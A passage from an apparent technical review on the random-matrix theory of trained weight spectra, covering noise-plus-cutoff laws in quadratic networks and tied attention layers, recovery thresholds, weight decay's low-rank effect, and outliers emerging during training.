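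The integral is infinite wherever the target has a positive density of eigenvalues, so noise can close a gap in the target's spectrum but cannot create one. If the target's eigenvalues are spread continuously from zero upwards, the student's spectrum will not split into two bulks at any sample size. Erba and colleagues therefore expect their results to carry over to targets whose non-zero eigenvalues are bounded away from zero.

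Capitaine and colleagues also proved that the separation is exact for Hermitian noise matrices with independent entries, meaning that a gap divides the eigenvalues of the noisy matrix into groups of the same sizes as the corresponding groups in the target. In the example with α = 1 and d = 400, the upper bulk should contain 80 values, one for each hidden unit of the target. The rank of the target is the number of values above the gap, which is smaller than the number of non-zero values, about 230.

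### A group of equally strong features

Suppose that a fraction q of the target's eigenvalues equal s and the rest are zero. For u between 0 and s, the integral is

(1 − q)/u² + q/(s − u)².

It is smallest when u/(s − u) = ((1 − q)/q)^(1/3), where it equals ((1 − q)^(1/3) + q^(1/3))³/s². The gap therefore opens when δ falls below

δ_c = s / ((1 − q)^(1/3) + q^(1/3))^(3/2).

As q tends to zero, δ_c tends to s, the threshold for a single signal. δ_c is 0.64s at q = 0.05 and 0.54s at q = 0.2, and it reaches its minimum of 0.5s at q = 0.5. The formula is symmetric in q and 1 − q because a small group of zeros among many signals is as easy to separate as a small group of signals among many zeros.

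The relation between δ and the error gives a lower bound on the number of samples. The error E = 2αδ² − Δ/2 cannot be negative, so δ can only reach δ_c if

α ≥ Δ/(4δ_c²).

For s = 1, q = 0.2 and Δ = 0.5, the bound is about 0.43. Doubling the strength of the features would divide it by four. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because it leaves out the student's own error, which adds to the noise. Without label noise, the bound is zero and therefore uninformative.

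For the random target, one can find the threshold directly from the transform. A matrix built from κ*d independent random vectors, plus symmetric noise of level δ, satisfies

z = 1/g + κ*/(√κ* − g) + δ²g,

which is equivalent to the cubic equation that Erba and colleagues solve for the density. In a gap z falls as g rises, so 1/g² − κ*/(√κ* − g)² must exceed δ². Its largest value in the relevant range is at g = √κ*/(1 − κ*^(1/3)), and the gap opens when

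δ² < (1 − κ*^(1/3))³/κ*.

For κ* = 0.2, the right-hand side is 0.36, so the threshold for δ is 0.60. The lower bound on α is then 0.35, but the split happens at α = 0.65. There, E is about 0.22 and the label noise contributes Δ/2 = 0.25, so the student's remaining error disturbs the estimate almost as much as the label noise does. As κ* approaches 1, the target's smallest non-zero eigenvalue and the threshold for δ both approach zero.

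### When the noise is in the weights themselves

In the trained quadratic network, sampling noise acts on S, which is quadratic in the weights. In *BBP Phase Transition for an Extensive Number of Outliers*, Forner, Maloney and Rosenow (2025) studied the same kind of transition for noise added directly to a rectangular weight matrix, W = W₀ + M, with p rows and q columns, where p ≥ q. The noise M has independent Gaussian entries of variance σ²/p. The signal W₀ has r nonzero singular values, all equal to θ, and the ratio r/q stays fixed as the matrix grows.

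The non-rigorous replica method gives an equation of degree four for the transform of WᵀW. Its general form, which covers any distribution of signals, agrees with an earlier result of Dozier and Silverstein. The spectrum has one bulk when the signals are weak and splits into two when they are stronger, with a fraction r/q of the values in the upper bulk. Simulations with 2,000-by-1,000 matrices and r/q = 0.2 match the predicted densities before and after the split.

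If r/q is small, the critical signal strength is

θ²/σ² ≈ 1/√A + (3/2)(1 + √A)^(2/3) A^(−5/6) (r/q)^(1/3), with A = p/q.

The first term is the BBP threshold for a fixed number of signals. The second grows so steeply from zero that even a small fraction of signals raises the threshold considerably. For symmetric noise, the formula for δ_c gives the same exponent, with s/δ ≈ 1 + (3/2)q^(1/3), where q is again the fraction of signals. The cube root comes from the choice of u in the integral. The point u must be far enough from s that q/(s − u)² does not become large, and the best distance shrinks only as q^(1/3).

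For square matrices, Forner and colleagues also found the threshold exactly. The table compares it with the threshold for symmetric noise.

| Share of directions that carry a signal | Critical s/δ, noise added to S* | Critical θ/σ, noise added to a square W₀ |
|---|---|---|
| A single direction | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 1.33 | 1.26 |
| 5% | 1.57 | 1.44 |
| 20% | 1.86 | 1.65 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.73 |

The signal s in one column is an eigenvalue of S*, while θ in the other is a singular value of the weight matrix. Lauditi and colleagues connect the transition for large groups of signals to trained networks with many outputs, where the whole bulk of the spectrum changes shape instead of a few outliers separating from it.

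The same method works for signals of different strengths, but the problem is harder. If the signals take k distinct values, each with a fixed share of the spectrum, the equation has degree 2k + 2. For a signal whose eigenvalues follow a power law with exponent −2, Forner and colleagues obtained an equation that a computer can solve. The upper part of the resulting spectrum keeps the power law, and their simulations agree with this result.

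### How the cutoff can erase the noise bulk

When the spectrum of S* + δZ has a gap, the shape of the trained spectrum also depends on the cutoff τ, which training subtracts. If τ lies inside the noise band, the trained spectrum has an atom at zero, the rest of the noise band and a separate learned bulk. If τ lies in the gap, the noise band disappears, leaving one learned bulk separated from an atom at zero whose mass is exactly the target's share of zeros. If τ is large enough to lie inside the learned bulk, training also removes the weakest features.

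For small δ, the noise band of the random target is nearly a semicircle that ends at 2δ√(1 − κ*). With many samples, δ² is close to Δ/(4α) and τ is close to λ̃/(4α). The cutoff reaches the end of the noise band when

λ̃ ≈ 4√(αΔ(1 − κ*)).

For κ* = 0.2, Δ = 0.5 and α = 10, this is about 8, which is 400 times the weight decay in the experiments. At fixed weight decay, the cutoff falls as 1/α, while the width of the noise band falls more slowly, as 1/√α, so a noise bulk that the cutoff has removed can reappear as the sample grows. The weight decay has to increase in proportion to √α to keep the bulk out of the spectrum.

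Erasing the noise bulk also lowers every learned eigenvalue by τ. If τ = cδ√(1 − κ*) and δ is small compared with the target's non-zero eigenvalues, the error is E = C(c)δ², with

C(c) = κ*(2 − κ*) + κ*(1 − κ*)c² + (1 − κ*)²K(c).

Here K(c) is the integral of (y − c)² over the part of the standard semicircle density above c. The first term of C is the noise involving the target's directions, the second is the error that the cutoff introduces in the learned eigenvalues, and the third is the noise that remains after the cutoff. For κ* = 0.2, C is 0.68 without a cutoff and 1.00 when the cutoff is just large enough to remove the whole noise bulk. The minimum is 0.51, at c ≈ 0.66, so the most accurate cutoff leaves part of the noise bulk in place. Removing the whole bulk gives a lower error than using no cutoff only if κ* is below 1/9.

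### Fitting the labels and recovering the target

Two other sample ratios mark changes in what the student can do. The interpolation threshold concerns the training data. Below it, many matrices S without negative eigenvalues fit all the labels exactly. Above it, only S* does if the labels have no noise, and no matrix does if they have some. For vanishing label noise and κ* below 1, Erba and colleagues found the threshold

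α_inter = (1 + 2κ* − κ*²)/4.

This follows from counting parameters. Without a cutoff, every pair of directions that includes a target direction contributes fully to p. Pairs of noise directions contribute one half on average, because half of the noise eigenvalues are negative. This gives p = (d²/2)(1 − (1 − κ*)²/2), and the threshold is n = p. When κ* ≥ 1, there is no noise band around zero, and the threshold is n/d² = 1/2.

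For κ* = 0.2 the threshold is 0.34. Label noise lowers it, and in the limit of very strong noise it reaches 1/4, the threshold for random labels. The same number appears in a geometric problem, where an ellipsoid centred at the origin can be drawn through n random points in d dimensions as long as n is below d²/4. Erba and colleagues use this result to argue against an earlier conjecture that put the interpolation threshold at d(m* + 1) − m*(m* + 1)/2 samples. For κ* = 0.2 the conjecture gives 0.18d², but exact fits exist up to 0.25d² samples even for random labels.

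The strong recovery threshold concerns the test error. It is the sample ratio above which the student recovers S* exactly from noiseless labels, when the weight decay tends to zero from above. Near perfect recovery, the error must satisfy both E = 2αδ² and E = C(c)δ². If 2α exceeds the minimum of C, no positive δ can satisfy both, so δ and the error are zero. The threshold is therefore

α_strong = ½ min C(c).

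Earlier work on matrix sensing had derived an equivalent result, which Erba and colleagues rederived from their equations. Without a cutoff, C(0)/2 equals the interpolation threshold, so the cutoff accounts for the entire difference between the two thresholds. The cutoff persists as the weight decay goes to zero because training then selects the exact fit with the smallest nuclear norm.

For κ* = 0.2, strong recovery needs α of about 0.256, compared with 0.34 for interpolation. The difference is larger for narrow targets. When d = 1,000 and the target has ten hidden units, the student recovers the target from about 23,000 samples, although infinitely many other matrices fit the labels until there are about 255,000 samples. A symmetric matrix of rank ten has 9,955 free parameters at this size, so recovery needs more than twice as many samples as parameters.

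The gap need not open at either threshold. It opens when δ falls below a positive value, δ_c. In the noiseless case with vanishing weight decay, δ tends to zero as α approaches α_strong, so the gap opens before the student recovers the target, and hence before interpolation ends. With Δ = 0.5, the gap opens only at about 0.65, after the interpolation threshold, which lies between 0.25 and 0.30. The student never recovers the target exactly in this case, because label noise leaves some error at every finite sample size.

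### Targets with few directions

If the target has far fewer than d hidden units, κ* is close to zero and the natural measure of sample size is ᾱ = n/(m*d) = α/κ*. The target's non-zero eigenvalues are then all close to 1/√κ*. In units of this value, each signal has strength 1 and the noise has level D = δ√κ*. Since the target's directions make up a vanishing share of the spectrum, they separate from the noise once D is below 1.

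A student that has learned nothing has error E = 1, which gives D² = (1 + Δ/2)/(2ᾱ). Without label noise, D falls below 1 when ᾱ exceeds 1/2. Learning starts there, at n = m*d/2 samples, if the weight decay is vanishingly small.

Each signal now produces an outlier at 1 + D², and the squared overlap of its eigenvector with the true direction is 1 − D². The noise band ends at 2D. The cutoff has to lie at this edge, because keeping any fixed fraction of the d noise directions would require of order d² parameters, many more than the m*d samples allow. Subtracting the cutoff leaves a learned eigenvalue of 1 + D² − 2D = (1 − D)². The error is the squared strength of the signal, minus twice its overlap with the estimate, plus the squared strength of the estimate:

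E = 1 − 2(1 − D)²(1 − D²) + (1 − D)⁴ = 6D² − 8D³ + 3D⁴.

Setting this equal to 2ᾱD² gives D = (4 − √(6ᾱ − 2))/3, and therefore

E = (2/9) ᾱ (4 − √(6ᾱ − 2))², for ᾱ between 1/2 and 3.

This formula comes from Erba and colleagues. The error is 1 at ᾱ = 1/2 and reaches zero at ᾱ = 3, so 3m*d samples suffice for perfect recovery. The error falls slowly at first. At ᾱ = 1 the outliers have already separated from the noise, but the learned eigenvalues are only a ninth of the true ones and the error is still 0.89. At ᾱ = 2 the learned eigenvalues are 0.52 times the true ones, and the error is 0.31.

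Label noise and weight decay both delay the start. Writing the weight decay as λ̃ = λ̄√κ*, the student learns nothing until ᾱ exceeds

max( (1 + Δ/2)/2, (λ̄ − 2(1 + Δ/2))/4 ).

The first expression is the point where the signals separate from the noise band. The second is the point where the resulting outliers rise above the cutoff, which is λ̄/(4ᾱ) as long as the student has learned nothing. For Δ = 0.5, the first expression is 0.625 and sets the threshold for λ̄ up to 5. For λ̄ = 10, the threshold is 1.875. Between 0.625 and 1.875, S* + δZ has outliers that reveal the target, but the trained weights are still zero apart from a vanishing share.

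With label noise, the error does not reach zero but falls as 3Δ/(2ᾱ) for large ᾱ. This is the leading term of the error formula, 6D², with D² = Δ/(4ᾱ). Noise in the learned directions contributes 2D² and the cutoff contributes 4D². Weight decay thus causes two thirds of the remaining error, but it also keeps the other d − m* directions free of noise.

These formulas come from taking d to infinity first and then κ* to zero. If m* stays fixed while d grows, the target's eigenvalues are of order √d, and the proof that replaces the inputs with Gaussian matrices does not cover this case. Defilippis and colleagues applied the same equations to such cases without a proof, including at sample sizes far below d², and found that the equations accurately predict simulated errors, including the constants.

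## Does an attention layer follow the same law?

The simplest attention layer follows the same law, apart from an overall scale factor. Boncoraglio and colleagues studied a layer with one head that uses the same matrix for its queries and keys. Its learned eigenvalues again come from adding noise to the target and applying a cutoff. The proof is less complete than for quadratic networks because an attention layer contains a nonlinear function that makes the training problem non-convex, but the predicted spectra agree with those of simulated layers.

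### The attention-indexed model

An attention layer receives a sequence of T tokens, each a vector of d numbers, and replaces each token with a weighted average of all of them. To find the weights, the layer multiplies each token by a query matrix to get its query and by a key matrix to get its key. The score of the pair (a, b) is the inner product of token a's query and token b's key. The softmax function then exponentiates every entry of the T-by-T score matrix and divides each result by the sum of the results in its row, so the weights in each row are positive and sum to one.

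With tied weights, the query and key matrices are the same p-by-d matrix W, and the score of two different tokens is

r_ab = x_aᵀ S x_b / √d, with S = WᵀW / √(pd).

The score of a token with itself, r_aa, has the same form, with its mean Tr S/√d subtracted. It therefore equals the output Tr[S X] of the quadratic network from the earlier sections. The other scores are also linear in S, so each sequence gives several linear measurements of S, and the layer applies a softmax to these measurements.

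The labels come from a target layer with a matrix S* in place of S. The target layer adds Gaussian noise to its scores before the softmax, with variance Δ for a token's score with itself and Δ/2 for the score between two different tokens. These targets belong to the attention-indexed model, which *Bayes optimal learning of attention-indexed models* (2025) analysed for an ideal statistician who knows how the data were generated. Boncoraglio and colleagues instead studied a layer trained with a squared-error loss and weight decay λ. The tokens are independent standard Gaussian vectors. The number of sequences n grows as d² and the width p as d, while T stays fixed.

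In one version of the model, the layer outputs the new sequence of tokens, and in the other it outputs the T-by-T matrix of attention weights. The two versions are equivalent for large d because random tokens are then nearly orthogonal to each other and nearly equal in length, so an error in the attention weights produces a proportional error in the output sequence. In training runs with T = 2 and d = 100, both versions had the same training and test errors to within the error bars.

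### The spectrum of the trained weights

In the limit of large d, the trained S has the spectrum of

η ReLU(S* + δZ − τI),

where I is the identity matrix and ReLU sets negative eigenvalues to zero. The noise matrix Z, the effective noise δ and the cutoff τ have the same meaning as in the quadratic network. The new factor η multiplies all the eigenvalues, so it stretches or shrinks the spectrum without changing its shape or the share of zeros.

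Label noise is one reason η can differ from 1. Noise in the scores can raise or lower an attention weight, but the softmax levels off near 0 and 1, so the average weight is less extreme than it would be without noise. The student predicts this average best with smaller scores than the target's. For the experiment described below, minimising the error over the scale gives η ≈ 0.87 in the limit of many samples. Singular values scale with √η, so they settle about 7% below the target's. More data brings the shape of the spectrum closer to the target's but does not remove this shrinkage.

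In the quadratic network, two equations determine δ and τ. Here one has to find a stationary point of a function of six numbers. The first three have a direct meaning:

- m is the overlap Tr[S* S]/d between student and target;
- q is the average squared eigenvalue of S;
- V measures how flat the loss is around the minimum.

The other three, m̂, q̂ and V̂, are their conjugate variables. They determine the spectrum through η = m̂/V̂, δ = √q̂/m̂ and τ = 2λ̃/m̂, where λ̃ = λ√(p/d) as before.

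The difficult part of the calculation is the effect of a single training sequence. If the student had not trained on this sequence, its scores z and the target's scores z₀ would be jointly Gaussian, with covariances given by m, q and the target. Training on the sequence moves the student's scores from z to the matrix h that minimises

‖softmax(z₀) − softmax(h)‖² + ‖h − z‖²/(2V),

where the second norm counts each pair of tokens once. The first term draws the student towards the label and the second keeps it near the value that all the other data favour. Without the softmax, h is a weighted average of z₀ and z, which leads to m̂ = V̂, so that η = 1 and the law takes its earlier form. With the softmax, a computer has to find h for many random draws of z₀ and z and average the results.

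The softmax also removes the convexity in S that made the quadratic problem tractable. The loss may then have many separate minima of nearly equal depth, which would make the formulas wrong. Boncoraglio and colleagues therefore require a stability condition, the replicon condition, under which approximate message passing returns to its fixed point after a small disturbance. They checked it numerically, and it held in every case they plotted. It holds by a smaller margin near the interpolation threshold when weight decay is weak, which is also where their solver is least accurate.

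They call the result a claim and only sketch its proof, which is missing two steps. The first is to show that the inputs can still be replaced by Gaussian matrices when each sample has several measurements instead of one. The second is to extend an existing proof for non-convex losses in the same way. Both steps look routine to them. The earlier argument that gradient descent cannot end in a poor local minimum relied on convexity, so for attention the evidence on this point is numerical.

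### Spectra of simulated layers

The main test used a target of rank 0.5d with independent random weights, label noise Δ = 0.5, weight decay λ = 0.01 and sequences of two tokens. Boncoraglio and colleagues trained layers with d = 200 by Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight, and pooled the singular values of 64 runs. The four sample ratios were:

| Sample ratio α | Training sequences |
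|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2,000 |
| 0.5 | 20,000 |
| 4 | 160,000 |
| 40 | 1,600,000 |

The histograms agree with the theory at all four ratios, including the share of singular values at zero. With the least data, most values are zero. As α grows, the non-zero values spread into a bulk. At α = 40 this bulk has split in two, with the learned features above and noise below.

The split comes much later than in the quadratic experiments, mainly because of the target. Its smallest non-zero singular value is 0.35, compared with 0.83 for the quadratic target of rank 0.2d, so the noise band must be much narrower before a gap can open. The gap criterion requires δ below 0.13 for this target and below 0.60 for the quadratic one. The softmax adds to the delay because, once a score produces a weight near 0 or 1, large changes in the score barely affect the label, so the label carries little information about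 the score.

A separate set of runs at d = 100 compared test errors for layers of width 0.75d and d. Both widths gave the predicted error, so a layer narrower than d can follow the law here too.

### What a longer sequence is worth

A sequence of T tokens has T(T + 1)/2 different scores, since r_ab = r_ba. The softmax hides one combination of them. Adding a constant to all the scores in a row leaves the attention weights in that row unchanged, and because the score matrix is symmetric, the constant has to be the same for every row. The labels therefore determine

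T(T + 1)/2 − 1 = (T² + T − 2)/2

numbers per sequence. For T = 2 the three scores are r₁₁, r₁₂ and r₂₂. The first row of attention weights depends only on r₁₁ − r₁₂ and the second only on r₂₂ − r₁₂, which makes two measurements. Three tokens give five. A single token gives none, because the softmax of one number is always 1.

If the student can fit every label exactly and the weight decay tends to zero, the softmax has no other effect. Fitting the attention weights then means solving these linear equations, and training finds the solution with the smallest nuclear norm. A layer trained on n sequences learns the same S as a quadratic network trained on n(T² + T − 2)/2 samples, with η = 1.

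The formulas for the thresholds agree with this count. The interpolation threshold, below which exact fits exist, is

α_inter = (∂J/∂δ) / (2δ(T² + T − 2)),

where J is the function from the quadratic network, evaluated at zero cutoff. Setting the number of samples equal to the number of fitted parameters in the quadratic network gives (∂J/∂δ)/(4δ), which is larger by exactly (T² + T − 2)/2. The threshold for perfect recovery without label noise, written in the notation used earlier, is min C(c)/(T² + T − 2) instead of ½ min C(c), which is the same ratio. For a random target of rank 0.2d and vanishing label noise, this gives:

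| Model | Measurements per sample | Exact fits exist up to α = | Perfect recovery from α = |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic network | 1 | 0.34 | 0.256 |
| Attention, T = 2 | 2 | 0.17 | 0.128 |
| Attention, T = 3 | 5 | 0.068 | 0.051 |
| Attention, T = 5 | 14 | 0.024 | 0.018 |

With positive weight decay, or more data than the student can fit, the equivalence is no longer exact. It still works well as an approximation. In Adam runs with two, three and five tokens, the test errors largely fall on one curve when plotted against the number of measurements. (The paper gives two expressions for the rescaled sample ratio, one of which divides by the number of measurements instead of multiplying. Only multiplication fits its thresholds.)

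A sequence contains only Td random numbers, so its roughly T²/2 scores can no longer behave like independent measurements once T is comparable to d. The theory keeps T fixed as d grows, so it does not cover the long sequences that language models process.

### Separate query and key matrices

Real attention layers have different query and key matrices. Their product M = UVᵀ need not be symmetric and has singular values in place of the non-negative eigenvalues of S. Weight decay still acts on the product as a nuclear norm. For any two factors,

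‖M‖∗ ≤ ½(‖U‖² + ‖V‖²).

The minimum of the penalty ½(‖U‖² + ‖V‖²) over all factorisations M = UVᵀ is exactly the nuclear norm ‖M‖∗. Let M = PΣQᵀ be the singular value decomposition. Then ‖M‖∗ = Tr Σ = Tr[PᵀU(QᵀV)ᵀ], which is at most ‖U‖‖V‖ by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and ‖U‖‖V‖ is at most ½(‖U‖² + ‖V‖²). The balanced factors U = PΣ^(1/2) and V = QΣ^(1/2) achieve equality. For example, if M has one nonzero singular value, equal to 4, two factors of size 2 give a penalty of ½(4 + 4) = 4, while factors of size 1 and 4 give ½(1 + 16) = 8.5.

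This argument concerns the global minimum. Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024) proved in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* that the same holds for local minima, for any differentiable loss. Let G be the derivative of the unpenalised loss with respect to M, and let the penalty be λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights. At a stationary point, GV = −λU and GᵀU = −λV. Multiplying the first equation by Uᵀ and the transpose of the second by V gives UᵀGV = −λUᵀU and UᵀGV = −λVᵀV. Hence UᵀU = VᵀV, which is the condition for balanced factors.

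Under gradient descent with very small steps, the terms containing G cancel in the derivative of UᵀU − VᵀV, so the difference decays as e^(−2λt). The penalty therefore turns into a nuclear norm at a rate that depends only on the weight decay, possibly long before the loss converges. Training of large language models usually stops before convergence, so this result is more relevant to them than one about minima.

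A two-layer linear network shows the effect on the singular values. Suppose the inputs are uncorrelated with unit variance and the input-output correlation matrix has singular values 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. With a penalty of λ = 0.4, training two factors reduces each singular value by 0.4, stopping at zero, which leaves 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. Training a single matrix with the same penalty divides all five by 1.4 and leaves the rank unchanged.

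Kobayashi and colleagues also found that weight decay considerably lowers the rank of both the query–key product and the value–output product in language models and vision transformers. The lower rank could harm performance in language models, and using a separate weight decay for the attention layers helped. The theory allows for this harm, since a large cutoff also removes weak features.

Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, trained language models with up to 4 billion parameters and found that a weight decay above the usual 0.1 led to better results after fine-tuning, sometimes even when it had made the model worse before fine-tuning. They list the effect on the attention matrices as one possible reason, along with less overfitting and representations that are easier to separate linearly. Weight decay acts on every layer, so these results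 do not isolate the contribution of low-rank attention.

### Training the product directly

One could also train the d-by-d matrix S directly, with a ridge penalty. This student is more flexible than one with factors because it can represent any symmetric matrix, including those with negative eigenvalues. Boncoraglio and colleagues compared the two on a target of rank 0.05d with T = 2, Δ = 0.05 and d = 100, choosing the best weight decay for each by cross-validation. The student with factors had a clearly lower test error at every sample ratio, and both error curves matched the theory.

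Without label noise the difference can be calculated. As the weight decay tends to zero, the error in the directly trained S is

E = Q*(1 − α(T² + T − 2)),

where Q* is the target's average squared eigenvalue. It reaches zero only when there are as many measurements as unknowns, at n = d²/4 for two tokens, whatever the rank of the target. (The paper gives the threshold as α = 1/2, which is correct if α counts measurements instead of sequences.) With factors, a target of rank 0.05d needs only about 0.046d² sequences. When the rank p* of the target is much smaller than d, the requirement falls to about 1.5p*d sequences of two tokens, so the relevant scale is d times the rank instead of d². For d = 1,000 and a target of rank ten, direct training needs 250,000 sequences and training with factors about 11,500.

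Most of this advantage comes from the nuclear-norm penalty. One could also apply the penalty to S directly, but that is harder to optimise because the nuclear norm is not differentiable where singular values are zero.

Factors can also help gradient descent to start learning. Xu, Sagitova and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Attention-Indexed Models*, analysed training with fresh samples at every step. They found that tied factors begin to align with the target after about d² log d samples under mild conditions, while direct training can remain uninformed on that scale. Two matrices without negative eigenvalues have a positive overlap Tr[S S*] even if their eigenvectors are unrelated, so the tied student starts with a gradient towards the target. A random symmetric S has an overlap near zero, so the direct student has almost no such gradient if the output depends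 on the scores through a function with no linear part, such as (x² − 1)/√2. With untied factors, the outcome depends on whether an early, fast shift in the average score creates a gradient towards the target.

### From one tied head to realistic attention

The spectrum probably keeps its general shape without tied weights. Boncoraglio and colleagues expect untied layers to behave similarly, and the nuclear-norm argument supports this. But the amount of data needed would change. An untied product has d² unknowns instead of about d²/2. Each sequence has T² different scores, but one per row is lost through the softmax, which leaves T² − T measurements. By this count, a target of full rank needs (T + 2)/T times as many sequences as with tied weights, or twice as many for two tokens. The formulas for the untied spectrum are still missing. According to Xu, Sagitova and colleagues, earlier exact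 analyses of this model were tractable only for one tied head in a single layer. Their own equations cover untied weights but describe how averages of matrix products change during training, and the researchers leave the connection with the spectrum to future work.

Setting the value matrix to the identity seems to be a milder simplification. A full value matrix would add d² unknowns, but each output sequence contains Td numbers, so on the order of d sequences should be enough to determine it, compared with order d² for the scores.

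Assuming unstructured tokens is a more serious restriction. If the tokens are Gaussian with covariance matrix C, the scores depend on the weights only through C^(1/2) S C^(1/2), and one can treat this product as the matrix to be learned. But weight decay still penalises the trace of S, which no longer equals the nuclear norm of the product. Directions in which the tokens vary little would have a higher effective cutoff than others, so a single number τ could not describe the spectrum.

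Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Attention Head Specialization*, treated several heads and structured tokens together, but gave each head only a single vector of weights. In their task, one token at a random position contains a mixture of hidden features, the others are pure noise, and the layer has to find the informative token. The number of samples is proportional to d. As the number of samples grows, the heads align with the features one after another, the strongest first, each at a sharp threshold. Simulations with two features of strengths 5 and 4 and d = 4,000 agree with the replica-method calculation.

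A layer with a fixed number of such heads has only that many singular values, so it has no bulk and the free-convolution law does not apply. It does have a counterpart to the band of learned noise. With weak weight decay and two heads, the heads differ from each other over a range of sample sizes only because they fit random fluctuations in the training data. Catteau and colleagues also trained small BERT language models on datasets of different sizes and found that heads that track grammatical relations appear abruptly over a narrow range of sizes. They leave to future work heads whose rank grows with d, each of which would have its own bulk.

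## Do the same spectra appear while a network is being trained?

The same spectra appear only in part during training. Outliers emerge from a noise bulk, and in quadratic networks with weight decay the final spectrum appears to follow the static law for the minimiser. Earlier in training, much of the bulk is noise left over from the random initial weights, which the static law does not include. Whether training removes this noise depends on the number of outputs, the weight decay and the amount of data.

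### Initial noise and sampling noise

Adding training steps and adding samples can both make an outlier appear, but they act on different noise. A linear model trained on squared error shows the difference. Take one direction in input space and let λ be the sum of the squared components of the training inputs along it. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with very small steps, the weights for this direction at time t are

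e^(−λt) × (initial weights) + (1 − e^(−λt)) × (target + fitted label noise).

*Random Matrix Theory of Early-Stopped Gradient Flow* (Coeurdoux, Ferré and Bouchaud, 2026) uses the matrix version of this formula. During training, the initial weights fade and the fitted label noise grows towards a final size of √(Δ/λ), where Δ is the variance of the label noise. This final size shrinks with more data but not with longer training, because λ is proportional to the number of samples.

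Initial noise and fitted label noise can each produce a bulk, and the two bulks can have the same shape. Retraining on the same data from new initial weights distinguishes them, because only the initial noise changes.

### A signal that emerges from a shrinking bulk

With infinitely many samples there is no sampling noise, and the initial bulk can be studied alone. Park, Bocchi and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics*, do this for a linear student with output Wx and a teacher uvᵀ, where u and v are unit vectors. The average gradient is W − uvᵀ, so a step with learning rate ε replaces W by (1 − ε)W + εuvᵀ. After t steps,

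W = (1 − ε)ᵗ W₀ + (1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ) uvᵀ.

Every step shrinks the initial bulk by the factor 1 − ε and strengthens the signal. Let the initial entries have variance σ²/d, and let r be the number of rows of W divided by the number of columns d. By the threshold for rectangular matrices, the signal separates once it exceeds r^(1/4) times the noise level σ(1 − ε)ᵗ, which happens at

t = ln(1 + r^(1/4)σ) / (−ln(1 − ε)).

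For a square matrix with σ = 1, the outlier appears when (1 − ε)ᵗ falls below one half. With ε = 0.1, this threshold is at t = 6.58, so the outlier first appears at step 7.

| Step | Signal strength | Edge of the bulk | Largest singular value | Squared overlap with the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 1.46 | 1.46 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.52 | 0.957 | 0.960 | 0.16 |
| 12 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
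| 30 | 0.96 | 0.08 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

The largest singular value is falling when the outlier appears, and it starts to rise only around step 12, so someone tracking only this value would miss the transition. The gap at step 7 is also far too small to see in a matrix of ordinary size.

A larger learning rate ε makes the transition happen earlier, and for this matrix a single step is enough if ε is between 0.5 and 1. Above 1, the initial noise changes sign at every step, and above 2, training diverges. Park and colleagues simulated 100-by-200 matrices and found that the outlier's position and its overlap with the teacher after one step matched the theory's predictions.

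### How limited data changes the transition

If the number of samples n is comparable to d, the update becomes

W ← W(I − εC) + εuvᵀC,

where C is the covariance matrix of the sampled inputs. Its eigenvalues follow a Marchenko–Pastur law and run from (1 − √(d/n))² to (1 + √(d/n))² when n is at least d. With n = 4d, this range is 0.25 to 2.25. At ε = 0.1, one step then shrinks the initial noise by 2.5% in the slowest direction and by 22.5% in the fastest, so the bulk changes shape as it contracts.

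Park and colleagues calculated the effect of one such step. With fewer samples per dimension, a narrower range of learning rates produces an outlier. For n = d, σ = 1 and r = 0.5, the outlier separates from the bulk as the learning rate increases, then merges with it again because a large step also amplifies the noise in directions where C has large eigenvalues. The comparison is between single steps at different learning rates, not between times in training. Simulations with 12,800 rows and n/d equal to 1, 3 and 10 agree with the calculation, and the results approach those for infinite data as n/d grows.

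When n is smaller than d, a fraction 1 − n/d of the input directions contains no data at all. No number of steps can shrink the initial noise there, and the student never learns that part of v. For a square matrix with noiseless labels and σ at most 1, following the update to convergence shows that an outlier remains only if

n/d > σ²(2 − σ²).

With σ = 1, this requires as many samples as dimensions (d), but with σ = 0.5, about 0.44d samples are enough. Smaller initial weights can therefore make a feature visible with less data.

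### An outlier that appears and later vanishes

Label noise can hide a signal again after it has emerged. Coeurdoux and colleagues show this for a linear model whose inputs vary much more in some directions than in others. In their main example, the input variance λ is 1 in half of the directions and 0.01 in the rest. Training is 100 times slower in the low-variance directions, and the label noise fitted there ends up ten times as large.

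The target is θvvᵀ, where v is a unit vector, and the spectrum is that of A + Aᵀ, where A is the trained weight matrix. This sum is easier to analyse than AAᵀ. By time t = 5, training is almost complete in the fast directions but only 5% complete in the slow ones. The target is easiest to detect at this point, and solving the outlier condition gives a threshold of about θ = 1.7. Over the next few hundred time units, training fits label noise in the slow directions, and the threshold rises to about 6.6. A target with θ = 6 therefore produces an outlier only temporarily. In simulations with 500-by-500 matrices, this outlier emerges from the bulk and later returns to it.

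More data would prevent the return. If the inputs and labels are rescaled to keep λ fixed, the final threshold is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples. With 30% more samples, the threshold would be about 5.8, so the outlier of strength 6 would stay.

Coeurdoux and colleagues conjecture that every target falls into one of three classes, depending on whether an outlier never appears, appears permanently, or appears temporarily. They show that temporary outliers do not occur when λ is nearly the same in all directions. They also find temporary outliers numerically for inputs with a power-law spectrum and in nonlinear networks. A temporary outlier's eigenvector overlaps most with v at some time while the outlier is present, which gives a spectral reason to stop training early.

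### Do quadratic networks end at the static law?

The static law for quadratic networks describes the minimum of the loss, so it contains no initial noise. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* (Martin, Biroli and Bach, 2026) studies the path to that minimum with n = αd² samples. It uses dynamical mean-field theory, a technique from statistical physics that replaces the training data with random noise of matching statistics. Because training reuses the same samples, the current gradient depends on earlier weights, and the theory includes a memory term to account for this.

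In the resulting equation, the student S moves towards S* plus a symmetric Gaussian noise matrix that changes over time. The noise variance follows the static theory's relation for δ², with the current error in place of the final error. With infinitely many samples, both the noise and the memory term vanish.

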